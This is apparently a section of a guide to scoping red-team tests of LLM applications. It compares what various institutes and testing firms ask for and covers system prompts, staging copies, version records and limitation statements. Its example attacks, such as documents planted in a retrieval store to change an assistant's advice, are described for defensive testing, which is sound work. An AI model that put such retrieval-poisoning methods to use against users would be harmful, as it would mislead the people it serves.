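The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has a much fuller list. (Red teaming here means testing an AI system from an attacker's point of view.) Under the guide, testers begin with system and network diagrams, which show how the model's inputs and outputs connect to other components, and then collect details of each component.

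The testing companies HackerOne and Cobalt ask for less in *H1 LLM Application Pentest* and *Pentest Preparation Checklist*, respectively. The table also includes Cobalt's requests from its published method.

| Material | Japan AI Safety Institute | HackerOne | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture diagrams | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| System prompt | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
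| Source code | For plug-ins, if available | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tools | Functions, versions and permissions | Number and type of agents | Not listed |
| Retrieval | Sources the model draws on | Whether the application uses it | Database, embedding model, ingestion and access controls |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Logs | If necessary | Not listed | Not listed |
| Earlier test results | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

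HackerOne and Cobalt need some of the answers to their published questions to set a price. HackerOne uses them to choose between two kinds of test and calculate the hours, and Cobalt charges by the application's complexity. The questions are not evidence that the resulting tests are good. Either firm may ask for more once work begins, but HackerOne's fuller test evaluates the system prompt, and a client who answers only the published questions will not have sent it. Clients should therefore offer a list of materials themselves.

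The Japan AI Safety Institute lets testers choose black-box or white-box testing separately for each component and attack scenario. It counts grey-box testing as a special case of white-box testing, so its labels, like those used by others, can't be assumed to mean the same thing elsewhere. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Penetrationstests* (2026), a handbook from a German IT security association, deliberately avoids the labels and lists the information needed for each kind of test. The handbook has modules for networks, web applications and mobile apps, but none for LLM applications.

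Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes a firmer position in *Ein Praxis-Leitfaden für IS-Penetrationstests* (2016), which predates LLM applications. It recommends white-box tests as a rule and warns that black-box tests miss weaknesses, take more effort and carry a higher, avoidable risk of accidental damage. For example, a tester who does not know that the advisory firm's assistant can close accounts might close one while experimenting.

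A scope also has to cover where attacks may start. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls these places access points, and its examples include the internet, an office, a data centre and the sources a model reads. Access points need their own entry because a tester who has read all the firm's code may still not be allowed to add a brochure to the document store.

The institute also advises agreeing on how far testers should go to confirm a weakness. They might only point out that an attack is possible, give evidence that it is likely to work, or carry it out. Without this agreement, a client could mistake a weakness suspected from reading code for one that testers had exploited.

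OWASP recommends setting minimum coverage before the test: which layers the testers will examine, how deeply, and with how many test inputs. The advisory firm could require a direct request to every tool, a planted document in every source and 60 tries of each main attack. The testers can then state in the final report where they fell short of those minimums.

### Who holds each item

A client should find the owner of each item before the test begins, because an approval that arrives on day eight of a ten-day engagement leaves testers little time to use the access.

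| Item | Usual holder | Form in which to share it | Fallback if refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Product team | Dated text, including any conditional parts | Supervised reading |
| Orchestration code | Developers | Read-only copy of the tested version | Supervised reading of the parts that handle money and permissions |
| Tool schemas | Developers or the tool's supplier | Export from the running application | List of tools, with what each can read or change |
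| Tool permissions | Operations team or the tool's supplier | List of permissions, with test credentials | Developers send the tester's requests and share the responses |
| Retrieval settings | Developers or data team | Settings file and list of sources | Direct searches from two test accounts |
| Logs and traces | Operations team; suppliers hold some | Full traces from a staging copy | Client looks up particular runs on request |
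| Evaluation records | Developers | Individual results with version details | List of what the developers tested |
| Safeguard settings | Security team or the filter's supplier | Settings file and a switch in the staging copy | Client reports which safeguard stopped each attempt |

The fallbacks are weaker because several depend on the client's staff to select or interpret the evidence. If a developer says the policy check ran, the report should attribute that statement to the developer.

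TeleTrusT observes that telling testers about weaknesses already found can help them establish the full extent of a problem, but may also lead them to test those areas less thoroughly than the client expected. A client can withhold these findings for the first few days and then share them, so the testers begin without knowing them and still have time to follow up.

### Sharing sensitive material

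The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information, required security measures, a ban on subcontracting and, where necessary, audits of the testers. The contract should also name any AI services the testers may use to analyse the client's material.

TeleTrusT recommends exchanging large amounts of data through an encrypted data room that only authorised people can open and that logs each transfer. For code, a read-only repository is usually more convenient, because testers can search it and run scanners. The client can supply only the version under test, without its history, which may contain keys that developers have since deleted. Closing the repository afterwards does not erase downloaded copies, so the contract needs a deletion date.

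With supervised viewing, the tester reads the material on the client's screen or laptop and takes no copy. This suits a short, valuable item, such as the advisory firm's formula for ranking funds. It works badly for a large codebase because it occupies a member of staff and the tester usually cannot run tools.

Before sharing a prompt or settings file, the client should replace each secret with a label such as "market-data key, read-only". If the client deletes the key instead, the tester will not learn that the prompt contained one. The client should leave rules such as the £5,000 limit in place, even if they may feel confidential, because the tester needs to see them.

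A staging copy is a separate installation that imitates the live application. TeleTrusT notes that testers can attack it more aggressively without disrupting customers, but says the results are valid only if its configuration matches production. It recommends filling the copy's databases with anonymised or pseudonymised data.

That is difficult with free text. If the firm changes Ben's name in a letter about inheritance tax, the £40,000 gift and its date may still identify him. Invented letters avoid this risk. The invented data should keep the features that matter to the tests, including customers with different permissions, documents long enough for the software to split, and at least one old fund with a charge formula.

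Some logs may be available only from outside suppliers. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises testers to request these logs and to check in advance which service can record the information they need. It also advises the client to close temporary accounts and restore any relaxed defences after the test. The report also needs strict protection.

### Recording versions

Suppose a planted brochure changes the assistant's advice in six of 30 tries on Monday. A developer edits the system prompt on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the same attack fails in all 30 tries. A report that combines the results as six in 60, or 10%, describes neither version of the application. If the tries were independent and the success rate was still 20%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be about 0.1%, so the edit probably made a difference. A tester who does not know about the edit might attribute the change to chance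 or look for a fault in the test.

The simplest solution is to freeze the staging copy for the whole engagement. Developers can keep changing the live product, and the testers can check their main findings against its latest version at the end. The report should include a record like this one.

```
application code   version 8.2
system prompt      revision 41
model              provider's exact version name and settings
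tool schemas       exported on 2 March
retrieval          settings revision 12, documents copied on 2 March
safeguards         input filter version 3.1, limit 0.80
```

The client may be unable to freeze the model if the provider updates it without notice. The testers can then send the same small set of requests each morning and compare the replies. A clear change suggests an update, although random variation can hide a small one. The testers should also record the time of every attempt so that the client can match results to any change the provider announces later.

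The record is also necessary for retesting. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks testers to keep enough detail to reproduce an attack after the client has fixed the weakness. It also lists system prompt changes, model updates and new security measures among the reasons for further testing. If the record shows that the testers assessed prompt revision 41, a client now using revision 55 can ask what has changed since.

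### Starting outside and opening the internals later

A client who wants both an outsider's view and a thorough search can divide one engagement into stages. The testers begin with an ordinary account and record their findings. The client then releases the internal material, and the same testers continue testing with it. The order cannot be reversed, because testers who have read the system prompt can no longer test as outsiders.

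A one-day outside stage adds almost nothing to the cost, because the informed team's ten-day plan already included a day of exploration and standard attacks. A three-day stage would leave only two and a half of the four and a half days planned for targeted tests, so the firm would have to pay for two more days at £1,000 each or accept a shallower search.

For that money, the firm learns what a newcomer can achieve in three days, which may help it decide how urgently to fix each weakness. It also gets a dated record of what the testers believed before they saw the internals. If the testers reported that the assistant had six tools and the schemas list ten, the firm learns how much of its product an outsider can miss.

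Comparing the two lists of findings does not fairly measure what inside access adds, because the testers know the product better by the second stage. A three-day stage also does not represent an attacker who has months, and TeleTrusT advises against taking realism too far.

BSI recommends a different sequence for websites, in which testers first examine the web application without its security gateway and test the gateway last. For an LLM application, this would mean testing with the input filter off and then on. This order is better for finding weaknesses behind the filter, but starting from outside gives a better estimate of what a newcomer would encounter. A client with only five days should usually skip the outside stage or limit it to one day.

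A staged test can easily fail for administrative reasons. If legal approval for the code takes two weeks, the second stage never happens and the client gets only a black-box test. The client should therefore put everything in the data room before the first day and open it to the testers on an agreed date. The transfer log will record when they first had access.

### When a vendor runs the application

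The first question in a Cloud Security Alliance blog post on scoping is whether the client uses an established provider's model through an API (an interface for other software). Such a client doesn't have the model's internals but does have its own prompt, code and settings. The university with the hosted tutoring assistant may have none of these.

The Japan AI Safety Institute considers black-box testing basically the only option for a commercial service. It expects testers to get few logs and possibly no information about system prompts or defences. Testers also have to respect any query limits and avoid attacks that could affect the vendor's other customers.

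The university still decides which course documents to upload, which staff and students have accounts, and what the assistant may access in the university's other software. It can give testers all of those settings, along with two student accounts and a lecturer account. This is enough to test whether the university has granted too much access, even if the tutoring software itself remains closed.

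The university can ask the vendor for a separate test installation and logs covering the test period. If the vendor also shares a summary of its own security assessment, it should include the version tested and the materials the assessors had. A vendor that will not release its prompt may still answer written questions, such as whether its software stops one student from opening another's work or only the model does. The report should record the reply as the vendor's statement, since nobody has tested it.

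TeleTrusT advises getting written permission from any software vendor or other outside company that the test could affect. It also recommends stating in the contract who will see the results. The vendor will probably want them, and needs at least the details of any flaw that only the vendor can fix.

### Writing the limitation statement

Readers of many reports can't tell whether an area passed or was never examined. TeleTrusT explains that a penetration test report normally omits tests that found no defects. A client who wants every test case listed has to say so during scoping, because the extra documentation takes time.

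OWASP asks testers to report untested threat categories explicitly, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings". It also asks them to report any route into a document store that they did not try. The Japan AI Safety Institute says a report should include high-risk scenarios even when the team decided not to run them for social or other reasons.

A general warning that testing was limited and may have missed vulnerabilities does not meet these standards, because it is true of every assessment. A useful statement links each missing item to a question. For the advisory firm, it might read as follows.

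> One tester spent ten working days, from 2 to 13 March, on a staging copy of the assistant. The version record lists its code, prompt, model and settings. The firm supplied the system prompt, tool schemas and retrieval settings. It withheld the orchestration code, including the policy checks, and all traces, and it did not allow direct requests to the transaction service. Four questions remain untested or unresolved. The first is whether anything besides the model always enforces the £5,000 daily limit. All 60 over-limit orders sent through the chat window failed, but the tester could not see what stopped them. Answering this requires the policy checks or direct access to the transaction service. The second is whether the application runs charge formulas from brochures as code, which requires the orchestration code to answer. The third is why 14 planted brochures had no effect. Without traces,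 the tester could not tell whether the model received them. The fourth is whether a customer's complaint can run a script on the staff summary page, which the firm excluded from the scope. The lack of findings in these areas is not evidence that they are secure.

The firm can act on each entry by releasing the missing item, commissioning a further test or accepting the risk, so the entries belong in the main list of findings, each with an owner and a date. The report should mark them as untested so that nobody counts them as confirmed vulnerabilities. The testers can rank them by the harm an undiscovered flaw could do, which puts the transfer limit and the charge formulas first.
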